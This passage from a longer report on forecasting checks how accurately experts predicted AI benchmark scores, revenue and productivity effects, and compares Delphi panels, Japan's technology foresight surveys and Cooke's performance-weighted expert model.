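The 2016 ESPAI asked when tasks would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do them within a year if it chose to. Nobody outside the labs can observe that directly, so Levermore counted a milestone only if an AI system had publicly reached it, which he acknowledges probably makes his count too low. He estimated that 10 milestones had been reached, with a 90% confidence interval from 7 to 15.

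That uncertainty has a large effect on the score. If the experts had given a task a 30% chance, changing the judgement from no to yes would raise its penalty from 0.09 to 0.49. Five such changes would increase the total from 10 milestones to 15 and raise the average score for the 32 tasks from 0.19 to 0.25, no better than always saying 50%.

Organisations can revise a benchmark after people have forecast scores on it, so benchmarks are less objective than they seem. Epoch AI found errors in 43% of the problems in the three easier tiers of FrontierMath's first version and in 40% of those in the hardest tier. It now rescales scores from that version when it combines them with other results. If systems couldn't get credit for any of the flawed problems, a perfect system would have scored only 57% on the easier tiers. A forecast of 80% could then be wrong on the first version but right on the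 revised one.

Benchmarks can also stop being useful before a question resolves. *One Capability or Many?* cites a finding that nearly half of 60 benchmarks are saturated, and that saturation is more common among older ones. Companies have little reason to keep reporting results on a test that every new model passes. A question that runs to 2030 should therefore state which version of the benchmark counts, who must run it, and what the judge should do if nobody does.

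### Scoring a group and its members

Levermore scored the median answers of the 2016 respondents, not each person's forecasts. A group can score much better than its typical member because individual errors partly cancel out. In the XPT, FRI found that taking the median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual forecasts.

For the Brier score, there is an exact relationship if we combine the group's forecasts by taking the mean:

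average of the members' scores = score of the mean forecast + variance of the forecasts

Suppose three people say 10%, 30% and 80%, and the event happens. Their scores are 0.81, 0.49 and 0.04, which average about 0.45. The mean forecast of 40% scores 0.36, and the difference of 0.09 is the variance of their forecasts. The mean forecast never scores worse than the average of the individual scores, and its advantage grows as the forecasters disagree more.

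The median doesn't have this guarantee. In the example, the median is 30%, which scores 0.49, worse than the members' average score. If the event hadn't happened, the median would have scored 0.09, better than both the mean forecast (0.16) and the members' average score (0.25).

Comparing the median of a large survey with one forecaster's record is unfair because only the survey benefits from averaging. A good score for the survey also doesn't mean that a randomly chosen respondent would forecast well.

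## How accurate expert forecasts of AI have been

Few expert forecasts about AI can be checked against outcomes yet. The exceptions include some of the 2016 ESPAI's forecasts for 32 narrow tasks, which range from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel.

### The 2016 milestones

Levermore (2023) judged the tasks in February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. Respondents had estimated when there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that a leading lab could do each task within a year if it tried. To allow for that year, he used their probabilities for five and a half years after the survey. For writing good Python code, for example, the median answers were 3, 10 and 20 years. Five and a half years falls between the first two, and he rounded down to a 10% chance.

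By his estimate, the forecasts implied that AI would reach about nine of the 32 tasks, and it had reached 10.

| Chance the median respondent gave | Tasks | Tasks AI had reached |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 4 | 0 |
| 10% to 49% | 20 | 6 |
| 50% to 89% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 1 |

The errors went in both directions. AI had achieved six tasks whose forecast probability Levermore rounded to 10%, including transcribing speech, writing Python and answering open-ended questions. It had not achieved four that respondents thought at least 50% likely: beating the best players at StarCraft and at Angry Birds, learning Atari games in 20 minutes, and folding laundry. Levermore concluded that text and coding had advanced faster than the experts expected, and games and robotics more slowly.

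The slow progress in games may reflect a lack of effort by labs rather than a forecasting error. Levermore counted only what labs had done in public, not what they could have done. Levermore thinks no AI has beaten people at Angry Birds mainly because no lab has seriously tried. If labs had ignored other tasks too, the score understates how accurate the experts were.

Levermore first gave the median forecasts a Brier score of 0.19, then corrected it to 0.21 after a reader challenged two of his judgements. He decided that AI hadn't beaten the best StarCraft players, and that it could explain its moves in computer games. The first change didn't affect the score, because the StarCraft forecast was 50%, which gets a penalty of 0.25 whether or not the task has been achieved. The whole increase came from the second change, which raised the penalty for that task from 0.01 to 0.81 and so added 0.025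 to the average over 32 tasks.

Another close call was whether AI could write a high-school history essay that would get a high mark. Levermore judged that it couldn't, partly because a teacher had given two ChatGPT essays 9 out of 20 or less. He accepted that Microsoft's Bing chatbot, released slightly too late for his count, might change the answer. Counting the task as achieved would have worsened the score to 0.24.

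The correction also removes most of the experts' lead over someone who answered 31% for every task, who would have scored just under 0.215.

Levermore warns that his rounding penalises the experts unfairly, but it seems to have made little difference. Drawing straight lines between each task's three stated points, instead of rounding down, gives a score of about 0.22. To test whether the experts had been too optimistic or too pessimistic overall, he multiplied all their waiting times by 1.5, which worsened the score to 0.26 or 0.27 (he gives both), and divided them by 1.5, which worsened it to 0.29. This suggests that their dates were about right on average, at least for the first few years.

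In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander graded the same forecasts by comparing each median date with the year in which AI achieved the task. He counted six dates that were too early and six that were too late. His table seems to contain eight that were too early, including those for tasks AI still hadn't achieved when the date passed. On either count, the forecasts had no strong overall bias toward early or late dates.

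Levermore could test only eight of the 32 median dates, because the other 24 were still in the future. By late 2026, 28 had passed, so a new scoring would be much more informative. No new scoring seems to have appeared yet, and an assessor who kept Levermore's one-year allowance would have to wait until 2027.

### The same tasks in 2022

AI Impacts asked about these tasks again in the summer of 2022, and the new forecasts look much less accurate. In 2023, Alexander found that AI had achieved nine of the tasks, all before the median forecast date.

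In 2023, this tally could show that forecasts were too late but not that any were too early, because the earliest median date in the 2022 answers was 2024. Lehmann described this bias towards early results.

Alexander's better argument, though, is that AI had reached eight of the nine tasks before the year by which respondents gave it even a 10% chance of doing so. If a panel is well calibrated, only about one task in ten, or about three out of 32, should ever arrive that early.

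AI had already done some of the eight tasks before the survey began. In 2019, a program called Pluribus had beaten professional poker players, including a winner of the World Series of Poker, yet the median respondent in 2022 expected AI to reach that level in 2027. Alexander considered whether such questions had confused respondents. For comparison, he looked at five tasks that ChatGPT completed about three months after the survey. Respondents had expected those to take between four and ten years, so their errors weren't limited to questions about tasks AI had already done. But a respondent who failed to foresee ChatGPT would have got all five wrong.

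Alexander suggests that similar groups of researchers did well in 2016 and badly in 2022 because respondents pick a waiting time that sounds right for the difficulty of a task, whatever the year. Someone who always says "six years" for a fairly hard task will be right in 2016 if AI reaches it in 2022, but wrong if they repeat the answer in 2022. Between the two surveys, the median date for a task moved three years later, halfway between no change and the six-year shift expected if respondents had kept the same waiting time.

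This would mean that the 2016 respondents were partly lucky. Another possible explanation is that a rational forecaster may move a date later when AI still can't do a task after six years. But that can't explain why respondents predicted that AI would take years to master poker and Python when it had already mastered both.

### Test scores and the XPT

In mid-2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, held a contest for professional forecasters to predict the best AI scores on MATH, a benchmark of mathematics competition problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), the forecasters expected a best score of 12.7% on MATH by June 2022, and many thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely. The actual scores fell in the far upper tail of their forecasts.

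Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for the following year. In *AI forecasting two years in*, he says he recorded them on 17 July 2022 and judged them against the highest credible score that anyone had claimed by 30 June 2023. The best MATH score, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, so AI did slightly worse than he expected. The best MMLU score, 86.4%, fell at the 66th percentile, slightly better than he expected. One year of poor forecasts may have been enough for him to learn to expect faster progress.

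Other people learned at different speeds. Sarma and colleagues report that Steinhardt and the Metaculus community were the best calibrated in these contests, and that superforecasters on a site called Hypermind underestimated progress the most. Machine-learning researchers improved in the second year, but the superforecasters went on expecting too little. (*The AI Risk Spectrum* instead states that experts underestimated progress more than forecasters did, without separating the two years.)

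Between June and October 2022, forecasters in the XPT made predictions about both benchmarks and about QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension on long texts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) gives the probability each group had assigned to the results AI achieved.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
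| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold level at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

For the three benchmarks, these percentages are presumably the chances the forecasters gave to a score at least as high as the actual one. If so, a well-calibrated group would average about 50% over many questions, because half the results would land above its median and half below. The superforecasters averaged far less than that. The experts did better, and their 43.5% for QuALITY means the actual score was just above their median forecast.

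The experts' advantage on AI disappears when FRI includes the other subjects. Across all 38 resolved questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which wasn't statistically significant. On climate technology, the experts were less accurate than the superforecasters. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. The experts also expected cheaper green hydrogen.

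Specialists in both AI and climate expected more technical progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. The AI specialists may have understood their field better, but a general tendency to expect progress in one's own field would also explain both results.

Knowledge and practice still made a large difference. FRI also asked educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, about where the third-worst of a hundred participants would be. On these short-term questions, the median of participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual forecast. But FRI found only weak evidence that the median beat an algorithm that assumes nothing will change, and it didn't beat one that extends the recent trend.

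### Forecasts for 2025

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest invited people to forecast how AI would develop over the next year, and 421 did. In early 2026, Epoch AI published a review of the results written with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Most respondents came through social media or AI Digest's newsletter, so the sample wasn't an expert panel. About three-quarters said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, and 80% of those had five years or less. Half of the sample expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, far earlier than respondents to the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) did.

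The table compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the outcomes. Where the table gives two starting values, the second is the record after OpenAI announced o3, which raised the records on SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath.

| What people forecast | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human experts score 1) | 0.60, then 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
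| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

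Forecasters' predictions were about seven percentage points too high for SWE-bench Verified and more than three times too high for public concern. Some had reasoned, correctly, that companies train their models specifically to do well on SWE-bench and that scores tend to climb quickly once they pass the halfway mark. But when Epoch AI combined the results of all the models it had run, at least one of them had solved 87% of the problems, so a single model would have needed to do slightly better than all of those models together to match the forecast.

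The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, according to the project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Forecasters who expect very rapid progress can therefore overestimate benchmark scores, even in coding, where AI has advanced quickly.

The median forecast for FrontierMath was very close to the final score, partly by chance, because the errors of two groups offset each other. People who answered before o3 came out gave a median about 30% below the final score, and those who answered afterwards gave one about 10% above it. The second group seems to have over-reacted slightly to a dramatic result, whereas LEAP's time-horizon forecast suggests that experts revise their views slowly.

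Some participants also gave ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. These ranges were slightly too wide for SWE-bench Verified, where 87% contained the answer, and too narrow for Cybench (70%) and revenue (58%). Fewer than 150 people gave a valid range for any question, and they may have been the keener forecasters.

According to Epoch AI, the most striking result was how far forecasters underestimated revenue. The survey's starting figure was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. End-of-year figures would have put the total at about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, which would have given at most $19.2 billion from that base, but it grew almost fivefold. Although the forecasters were unusually optimistic about AI progress, they expected little more than half the actual revenue.

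Forecasters also predicted whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its models. The median probability was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three. Many forecasters had doubted that a model could give meaningful help to somebody with only basic training. OpenAI decides these ratings itself, so the question tested forecasters' judgement of the company as well as of the technology.

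### LEAP's first results

LEAP is young, and most of its questions are still open. In its fourth wave, from 20 November to 20 December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked panellists to predict the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025, matching the median forecast for 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, FRI's write-up of the wave, concludes that the final answer for 2026 will be at least 33%.

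The forecasting error is smaller than it sounds, because the set contained only 15 problems. One reader pointed out that GPT-5.2 had solved five of them. At the time of the survey, the four leading models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems. A model that could solve 20% of such problems in the long run would solve five or more out of 15 about one time in six. LiveCodeBench also keeps adding problems, and the question is about the best score, so with several models attempting several small sets, one of them will probably score above its true ability.

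The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) doesn't seem to have published a wider accuracy report on LEAP. Like the programming result, the forecast of METR's 80% time horizon suggests that experts underestimated progress. FRI noted that by May 2026 the record had almost reached the median expert's forecast for the end of the year. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster reported that their own mid-January prediction for the 50% time horizon looked clearly too conservative by early March. These two cases aren't independent, since both depend on METR's tests of the same new models.

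### A speed-up that turned out to be a slowdown

Experts made the opposite mistake about how much AI helps programmers. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and estimated how long each task would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided whether to allow AI for each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

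The researchers also gave specialists in economics and machine learning details of the study's design, the software and the developers' experience with AI, then asked them to predict the result. The table converts each answer into minutes for a task that would take an hour without AI.

| | Effect of AI on completion time | An hour's task would take |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% shorter | 37 minutes |
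| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% shorter | 37 minutes |
| Developers' forecast beforehand | 24% shorter | 46 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% shorter | 48 minutes |
| Measured | 19% longer | 71 minutes |

The experts predicted that AI would speed the developers up, but it slowed them down. Even after finishing the work, the developers believed that AI had saved them time. The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, so the true effect could have been small, but a speed-up close to the one the experts predicted was very unlikely.

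The experts had good reasons to expect a speed-up, because earlier experiments had found that AI shortened coding tasks by 21% and 56%. Those experiments used artificial tasks, such as building a very basic web server from scratch. The developers in METR's study worked on software they already knew well, which averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict quality standards. Becker and colleagues warn against applying their result to other kinds of work, and note that fewer than half of the developers had used Cursor before.

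METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that AI had shortened tasks by an estimated 18% for the returning developers (with an interval from 38% shorter to 9% longer) and 4% for the new ones (15% shorter to 9% longer). Both intervals include zero, so neither result clearly shows a speed-up.

The true effect is probably larger, because many developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours unaided. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so developers lost less money by refusing. METR calls its data only very weak evidence about the size of the change, but its *February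 2026 progress report* (2026) says the new data suggest a material speed-up.

The experts' forecast was about early-2025 tools, so the later figures don't make it correct. But the favourable end of the interval for the returning developers is 38% shorter, exactly what the machine-learning experts had predicted. Their forecast may have been roughly right for the tools available less than a year later.

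### Do experts underrate test scores and overrate practical effects?

The trial suggests that experts expect too little from AI on benchmarks and too much from it in practice. The table sorts the clearest cases by how AI did compared with the forecasts, including the two biosecurity cases from FRI's surveys. In those cases, AI matched top virologists on a written test years earlier than forecast, but gave novices no measurable advantage in a laboratory.

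| | More than forecast | Close to the forecast | Less than forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on tests | MATH, MMLU, the Mathematical Olympiad, the virology test, Cybench, OSWorld, LiveCodeBench Pro | RE-Bench, FrontierMath, QuALITY (for the experts) | SWE-bench Verified |
| Effects outside tests | Company revenue, OpenAI's rating for chemical and biological risks | | Developers' speed, novices' success in the laboratory, public concern |

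The evidence that people underestimate benchmark results is fairly good. Seven results were well above the forecasts and only one was well below. The forecasts come from several surveys between 2022 and 2025, so the errors aren't limited to one panel. But the seven results are far from independent, because better language models raised all of them. The AI Digest sample, which expected HLMI very soon, was also close on two of its five benchmarks and too high on a third. Whether people underestimate benchmark results therefore seems to depend on who they are and when they are asked.

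There is almost no support for the claim that forecasts overestimate AI's practical effects. Three of the five effects were smaller than forecast, but if errors were equally likely in either direction, at least three would be smaller than forecast half the time. One of those three, public concern, measures what people worry about, not how useful AI is. Company revenue, the best measure of what customers will pay for AI, was almost twice the forecast.

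The cases may also be unrepresentative. METR's trial became famous because its result surprised people, and it would have received much less attention if it had found the expected 38% speed-up. The 2016 milestone forecasts don't fit the pattern either, because their errors differed by type of skill. They were too pessimistic about text and code and too optimistic about games and robots.

Experts may overrate the help that today's AI gives and underrate how fast AI improves, which is a narrower and more plausible version of the claim. In a forecast several years ahead, these two errors would partly cancel out. The forecasts for the developer trial and the laboratory trial were about how much existing models would help people, whereas most of the benchmark questions were about how good future models would be. But this explanation rests on two trials, one of which had only 16 developers, and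 both used models from 2025 or earlier.

To compare properly how well experts forecast benchmarks and practical effects, researchers would have to ask the same people about both on the same day, before either outcome was known. FRI will soon be able to make a small comparison like this. The LEAP panellists who underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro also forecast what share of the people hired by the top 15 technology companies in 2026 would have a year's experience or less. The median expert expected the share to stay close to 7%, less than half its level in 2019 and 2023. Some panellists blamed AI for the low share and others blamed the wider economy, so even an accurate forecast would not show how much AI contributed.

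## Whether Delphi and performance-weighted panels predict better

Nobody can check the 2026 AI panel's estimates until about 2030, but some older Delphi forecasts in other fields can already be compared with what happened. Laboratory experiments suggest that Delphi does somewhat better than averaging people's separate answers. Giving more weight to experts who do well on test questions may also help, though this would be hard to apply to AI.

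### Fifty years of technology forecasts

Gordon and Helmer's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964) collected experts' forecasts at RAND for up to 50 years ahead, on subjects including automation, space travel and future weapons. The 50 years ended in 2014, but nobody seems to have published a full count of how many forecasts came true. *The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting*, which looks back on the RAND studies, accepts that forecasts are often inaccurate and argues that they should be judged by how well they separate genuine uncertainty from avoidable uncertainty. That may be a sensible aim for a planner, but a study could achieve it and still get most of its dates wrong.

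Japan has kept much better track of its forecasts. Its government has run a Delphi survey on science and technology about every five years since 1971. Experts forecast when each of several hundred developments will happen, usually within the next 30 years. *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) describes the official review of the first five surveys by the National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), which found that about 70% of the developments had come true.

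That figure includes topics that had only partly come true. *科学技術予測調査の実現率に関する調査* (2011), a report by Japan's Institute for Future Technology, shows the split between fully and partly realized topics about 20 years after each survey.

| Survey | Topics in the survey | Year of review | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 644 | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
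| 1977 | 656 | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 1982 | 800 | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 1987 | 1,071 | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| 1992 | 1,149 | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

Partial successes make up more than half of the headline rate in every survey, and 85% of it in the 1992 survey. Yokoo's definition of "partially realized" is broad, covering topics where only some of the content had happened and topics that had come true from some points of view but not others. By the end of 2009, the reviewers had put AI that mimics the brain's thought process in this category, along with space tourism around the Earth. They also included human efforts bringing the planet's heat budget into balance, though it's hard to see in what sense that had partly happened.

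The choice of topics also raised the rate for the first survey. According to NISTEP, its reviewers assessed 530 of the 644 topics. These were the topics with forecast dates before 1991, plus those with later dates that had already come true. Counting later topics only if they had come true is the bias towards early results that Lehmann described. If the reviewers had included all 644, the rate would have been about 53% instead of 64%. But that would unfairly count some topics as failures before their dates, so the reviewers should have dropped every topic that wasn't yet due.

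More importantly, the reviewers didn't compare the forecast year with the year a topic came true, because that year is often hard to determine. A topic that came true 15 years late could therefore count as a success. The forecast dates were somewhat informative, since topics with earlier dates were more likely to have come true by the time of the review. But 20% to 30% of the topics with dates after the review had also come true, at least partly. In the life sciences, this was the case for 29 of the 46 such topics in the 1992 survey.

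The figure was similar in a more recent review, 未来工学研究所's *未来科学技術の実現状況調査* (2023), where about 70% of 1,596 topics from surveys in the 1990s and 2001 had come true, again counting partial successes. This is slightly more impressive than it looks, because the earlier reviewers had judged 147 of those topics, all from the 1992 survey, unrealised.

Even a strict hit rate of 70% would be hard to interpret without a baseline, because the organisers choose the topics and a survey full of easy ones will get a high rate. NISTEP reports that topics on medicine and the environment came true more often than those on transport and energy, so the rate also depends on the mix of subjects.

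### Dates that kept moving and a sheep that didn't wait

Alexander suspected that AI researchers give a similar waiting time whatever year they are asked, and some of Japan's forecasts show the same pattern. In 1977, the panel expected a practical way to prevent cancer from spreading through the body by 1993. In 1982 the forecast was 1999 or 2003, depending on which group of experts answered, and in 1992 it was 2007 or 2011. In the ninth survey, in 2009–2010, it was 2023. Each panel expected to wait roughly 13 to 21 years.

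Experts made the opposite mistake with cloning. In the sixth survey, they forecast that cloning livestock from an ordinary body cell would become possible in 2015. In February 1997, soon after they answered, scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, who was already several months old. Yokoo attributes the miss partly to the Delphi method, which reports a median and so hides the few experts who see a breakthrough coming.

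A panel also can't forecast a development that the organisers leave out of the survey. 岸本 and 富澤 (2025), in *生成AIや人工知能に関するデルファイ調査検索による科学技術予測の推移*, searched the Delphi surveys for topics that mention AI. They found 14 in 1992, one in 2005 and none in 2010, two years before a neural network's victory in an image-recognition contest set off the current boom. There were 29 in 2019 and 44 in 2025. The search would have missed topics that described AI in other words. Even so, the surveys mentioned AI least just before it started to improve quickly. Hit rates can't reflect this omission because they cover only the forecasts that panels made.

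### Delphi against averages and meetings

Experiments can provide the baseline that Japan's reviews lack. Researchers assign some people to a Delphi procedure and others to a different one, ask everyone the same questions, and compare the errors.

Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed experiments comparing Delphi with other methods in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999). Delphi groups were more accurate than "statistical groups", in which researchers average the answers of people working alone, in 12 studies, less accurate in two and tied in two. They were more accurate than ordinary meetings in five studies, less accurate in one and tied in two, though Rowe and Wright's later chapter gives one tie for this comparison. The review found that Delphi had no consistent advantage over other structured methods.

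The evidence that Delphi beats a plain average is stronger than the evidence that it beats an ordinary meeting. If Delphi had no real advantage, it would win at least 12 of 14 decisive studies against averages less than 1% of the time, but at least five of six against meetings about 11% of the time. The advantage itself, however, seems to be larger over meetings. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, describe Delphi groups as "substantially" more accurate than ordinary meetings and only "somewhat" more accurate than plain averages.

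These results may not apply to real panels of experts. Many of the participants were students, and the tasks often included almanac questions such as the diameter of Jupiter. Researchers also simplified the procedure in different ways, for example by sharing averages without reasons. *Comparing face to face meetings nominal groups Delphi and prediction markets* (2010), which used ten factual questions, cautions that findings about group performance generally depend on the task. AI panels have a different task, because nobody on them knows whether a catastrophe will happen by 2030, whereas a participant might know the answer to an almanac question.

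### How a panel can agree on the wrong answer

Suppose five experts forecast the number of years until a breakthrough, and they answer 4, 12, 15, 18 and 20. The breakthrough happens after three years. Before then, the organisers share the median, 15, and everybody moves halfway towards it, so the new answers are 9.5, 13.5, 15, 16.5 and 17.5. The experts now agree much more, but the median is still 12 years too late, and the error of the most accurate expert has grown from one year to 6.5.

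The experts' average squared error nevertheless falls from 148 to 138. The two who answered 4 and 12 move away from the truth, but the two who answered 18 and 20 move towards it, and their squared errors fall by more than the others' rise. But the group's mean forecast gets slightly worse, rising from 13.8 years to 14.4. An experiment that measures each person's accuracy could therefore show a benefit from Delphi even when the group's forecast hasn't improved.

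Yokoo and Koshiba found in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight* that repeating the questionnaire with Japan's panels narrowed the spread of forecast dates, and moved the date two or three years later for about a fifth of the topics. NISTEP publishes the results of both rounds, so somebody could check which round was more accurate in older surveys, which would test Delphi better than any hit rate.

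The feedback panellists get between rounds affects how much they change their forecasts and whether those changes improve accuracy. In an experiment by Rowe and Wright (1996), some participants saw the group's averages, some saw other people's reasons without the averages, and some answered again with no feedback. Those who saw reasons changed their forecasts least, but their changes tended to make them more accurate. The other two groups made larger changes, which didn't tend to improve their accuracy. Rowe and Wright conclude that pressure to match the group changes more people's minds than information does, although information leads to better forecasts.

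Feedback can even make a Delphi panel's answers worse. In two studies, people who answered again without feedback did at least as well as Delphi groups. But the feedback in such studies has mostly been averages, which may be why it didn't help.

Knowledge of the subject matters too. In a 1971 experiment, Jolson and Rossow ran separate panels of computer-company staff and naval personnel. Over the rounds, both panels became more accurate on questions about their own field and less accurate on other questions. Perhaps people who know a subject can tell when the group's answer is better than their own, whereas people who don't have little reason to keep their first answer. If their colleagues are also guessing, they move towards an average of guesses.

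Extra Delphi rounds eventually stop helping. In one study accuracy improved until the third round and then declined, and in another it improved until the fourth and then levelled off. Rowe and Wright recommend about three rounds, five to 20 experts from different fields, and feedback that includes every expert's reasons as well as the average estimates. The 2026 AI panel followed most of this advice, but it had 272 members, far more than recommended.

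### Cooke's classical model

Delphi usually counts every expert's final answer equally. In *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), the mathematician Roger Cooke proposed testing the experts first and giving more weight to those who do well, a method he called the classical model.

The organisers begin with seed questions, whose answers they know or will soon know but the experts don't. For a panel on volcanoes, a seed question might be how much ash fell in a past eruption. Experts give their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for each seed question and for the questions the organisers want answered.

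The percentiles divide the possible answers into four bands. If an expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true values will fall in the lowest band, 45% in each of the two middle bands, and 5% in the highest. Let *p*₁ to *p*₄ be these expected shares and *s*₁ to *s*₄ the shares that actually occurred. The mismatch between them is

*I* = Σ *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ)

This is zero for a perfect match. With *N* seed questions, the calibration score is

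*C* = P(χ² ≥ 2*NI*)

where χ² follows the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard tool for testing whether counts fit a prediction. *C* is approximately the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.

An expert could get a good calibration score with very wide ranges that tell nobody much, so the model also measures how informative the ranges are. For each question, the organisers take an interval slightly wider than all the experts' answers. If *r*ᵢ is the fraction of this interval that lies in an expert's band *i*, the information for that question is

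Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ/*r*ᵢ)

The information score is the average across questions, and it rises as the expert's ranges get narrower. (For quantities that vary by factors of ten or more, the organisers use a logarithmic scale.)

Finally, the organisers give no weight to experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off, and weight each remaining expert in proportion to the product of their calibration and information scores. The cut-off discourages experts from giving ranges narrower than they believe in to raise their information score. The organisers often try several cut-offs and keep the one that gives the combined forecast its best score on the seed questions.

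The table shows an invented example with 20 seed questions. To keep the arithmetic simple, each expert gives the same ranges on every question, with a median of 50 on an interval from 0 to 100.

| | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values in each of the four bands | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 3, 7, 8, 2 | 6, 4, 4, 6 |
| 5th to 95th percentile | 20 to 80 | 35 to 65 | 45 to 55 |
| Calibration score | 1 | 0.27 | 0.0000014 |
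| Information score | 0.23 | 0.79 | 1.76 |
| Product | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.0000024 |
| Weight with a cut-off of 0.05 | 52% | 48% | 0% |

Chloe gives by far the narrowest ranges, but 12 of the 20 true values fall outside them, when only two should. Her information score is almost eight times Ana's, but her calibration score is roughly 700,000 times lower, so she would have almost no weight even without the cut-off. Ben is somewhat overconfident, but his ranges are half as wide as Ana's, so the two get similar weights.

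The calibration score also depends on the number of seed questions. If Ben had answered 40 questions with the same share of true values in each band, his score would have fallen from 0.27 to 0.048. That is just below the cut-off, so he would have received zero weight despite being no more overconfident.

### Whether the weights help on new questions

Abigail Colson and Roger Cooke compared performance weights with equal weights across 33 professional studies in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (2017). Performance weights did better in 32 of the 33 studies on the seed questions used to set the weights. This is weak evidence that they predict better, because the weights are chosen to suit those same questions.

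A fairer test used 80% of each study's seed questions to set the weights and the rest to score the combined forecasts. Performance weighting won in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that lopsided would happen less than once in 1,000 times. The score multiplies calibration by information, though, and the performance-weighted forecasts were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones but less well calibrated. An engineer who needs a range narrow enough to use might accept that tradeoff. Equal weights may be safer for estimating the probability of a catastrophe, where overconfidence could be very harmful.

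In *Comment on Cooke's Classical Method* (2008), Robert Clemen left out one seed question at a time, set the experts' weights using the others, and found no convincing advantage over equal weights. Cooke objected that this test is biased against his method. Leaving out a question that an expert got badly wrong raises that expert's weight, and the test then applies the raised weight to that same question. The objection is fair, and holding back several questions at once reduces the problem. But neither test uses the questions that the panel was convened to answer, since those usually have no known answers.

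Rowe and Wright advise organisers to weight all experts equally. The choice between equal and performance weighting may often matter less than one would expect from the debate over it. In a 2019 study of sea-level rise from melting ice sheets, Bamber and colleagues used Cooke's method with 22 experts. For 2050 under strong warming, their performance-weighted median was close to the equally weighted one.

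### Talking before the final estimate

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), which Hanea and colleagues described in 2017, combines parts of Delphi and performance-weighted panels. Experts first research the question and answer privately. They then see the group's anonymous answers and discuss the reasons for the differences, usually with a facilitator, but they don't have to reach agreement. Each expert then gives a second private estimate, and the organisers combine these mathematically, with equal or performance-based weights.

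Discussion lets an expert ask what a colleague meant, which a written summary doesn't, but it may give too much influence to whoever argues best. Studies of a similar method, the nominal group technique, don't settle whether discussion improves accuracy. Rowe and Wright list two that found discussion groups more accurate than Delphi groups, three that found no notable difference, and one that found Delphi groups more accurate.

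### Seed questions about AI

Cooke's method would be attractive for AI because the experts disagree so much. If a short test of seed questions could show which experts deserve more weight, a panel might not have to average an estimate of 0.01% with one of 20%. But good seed questions about AI are hard to write.

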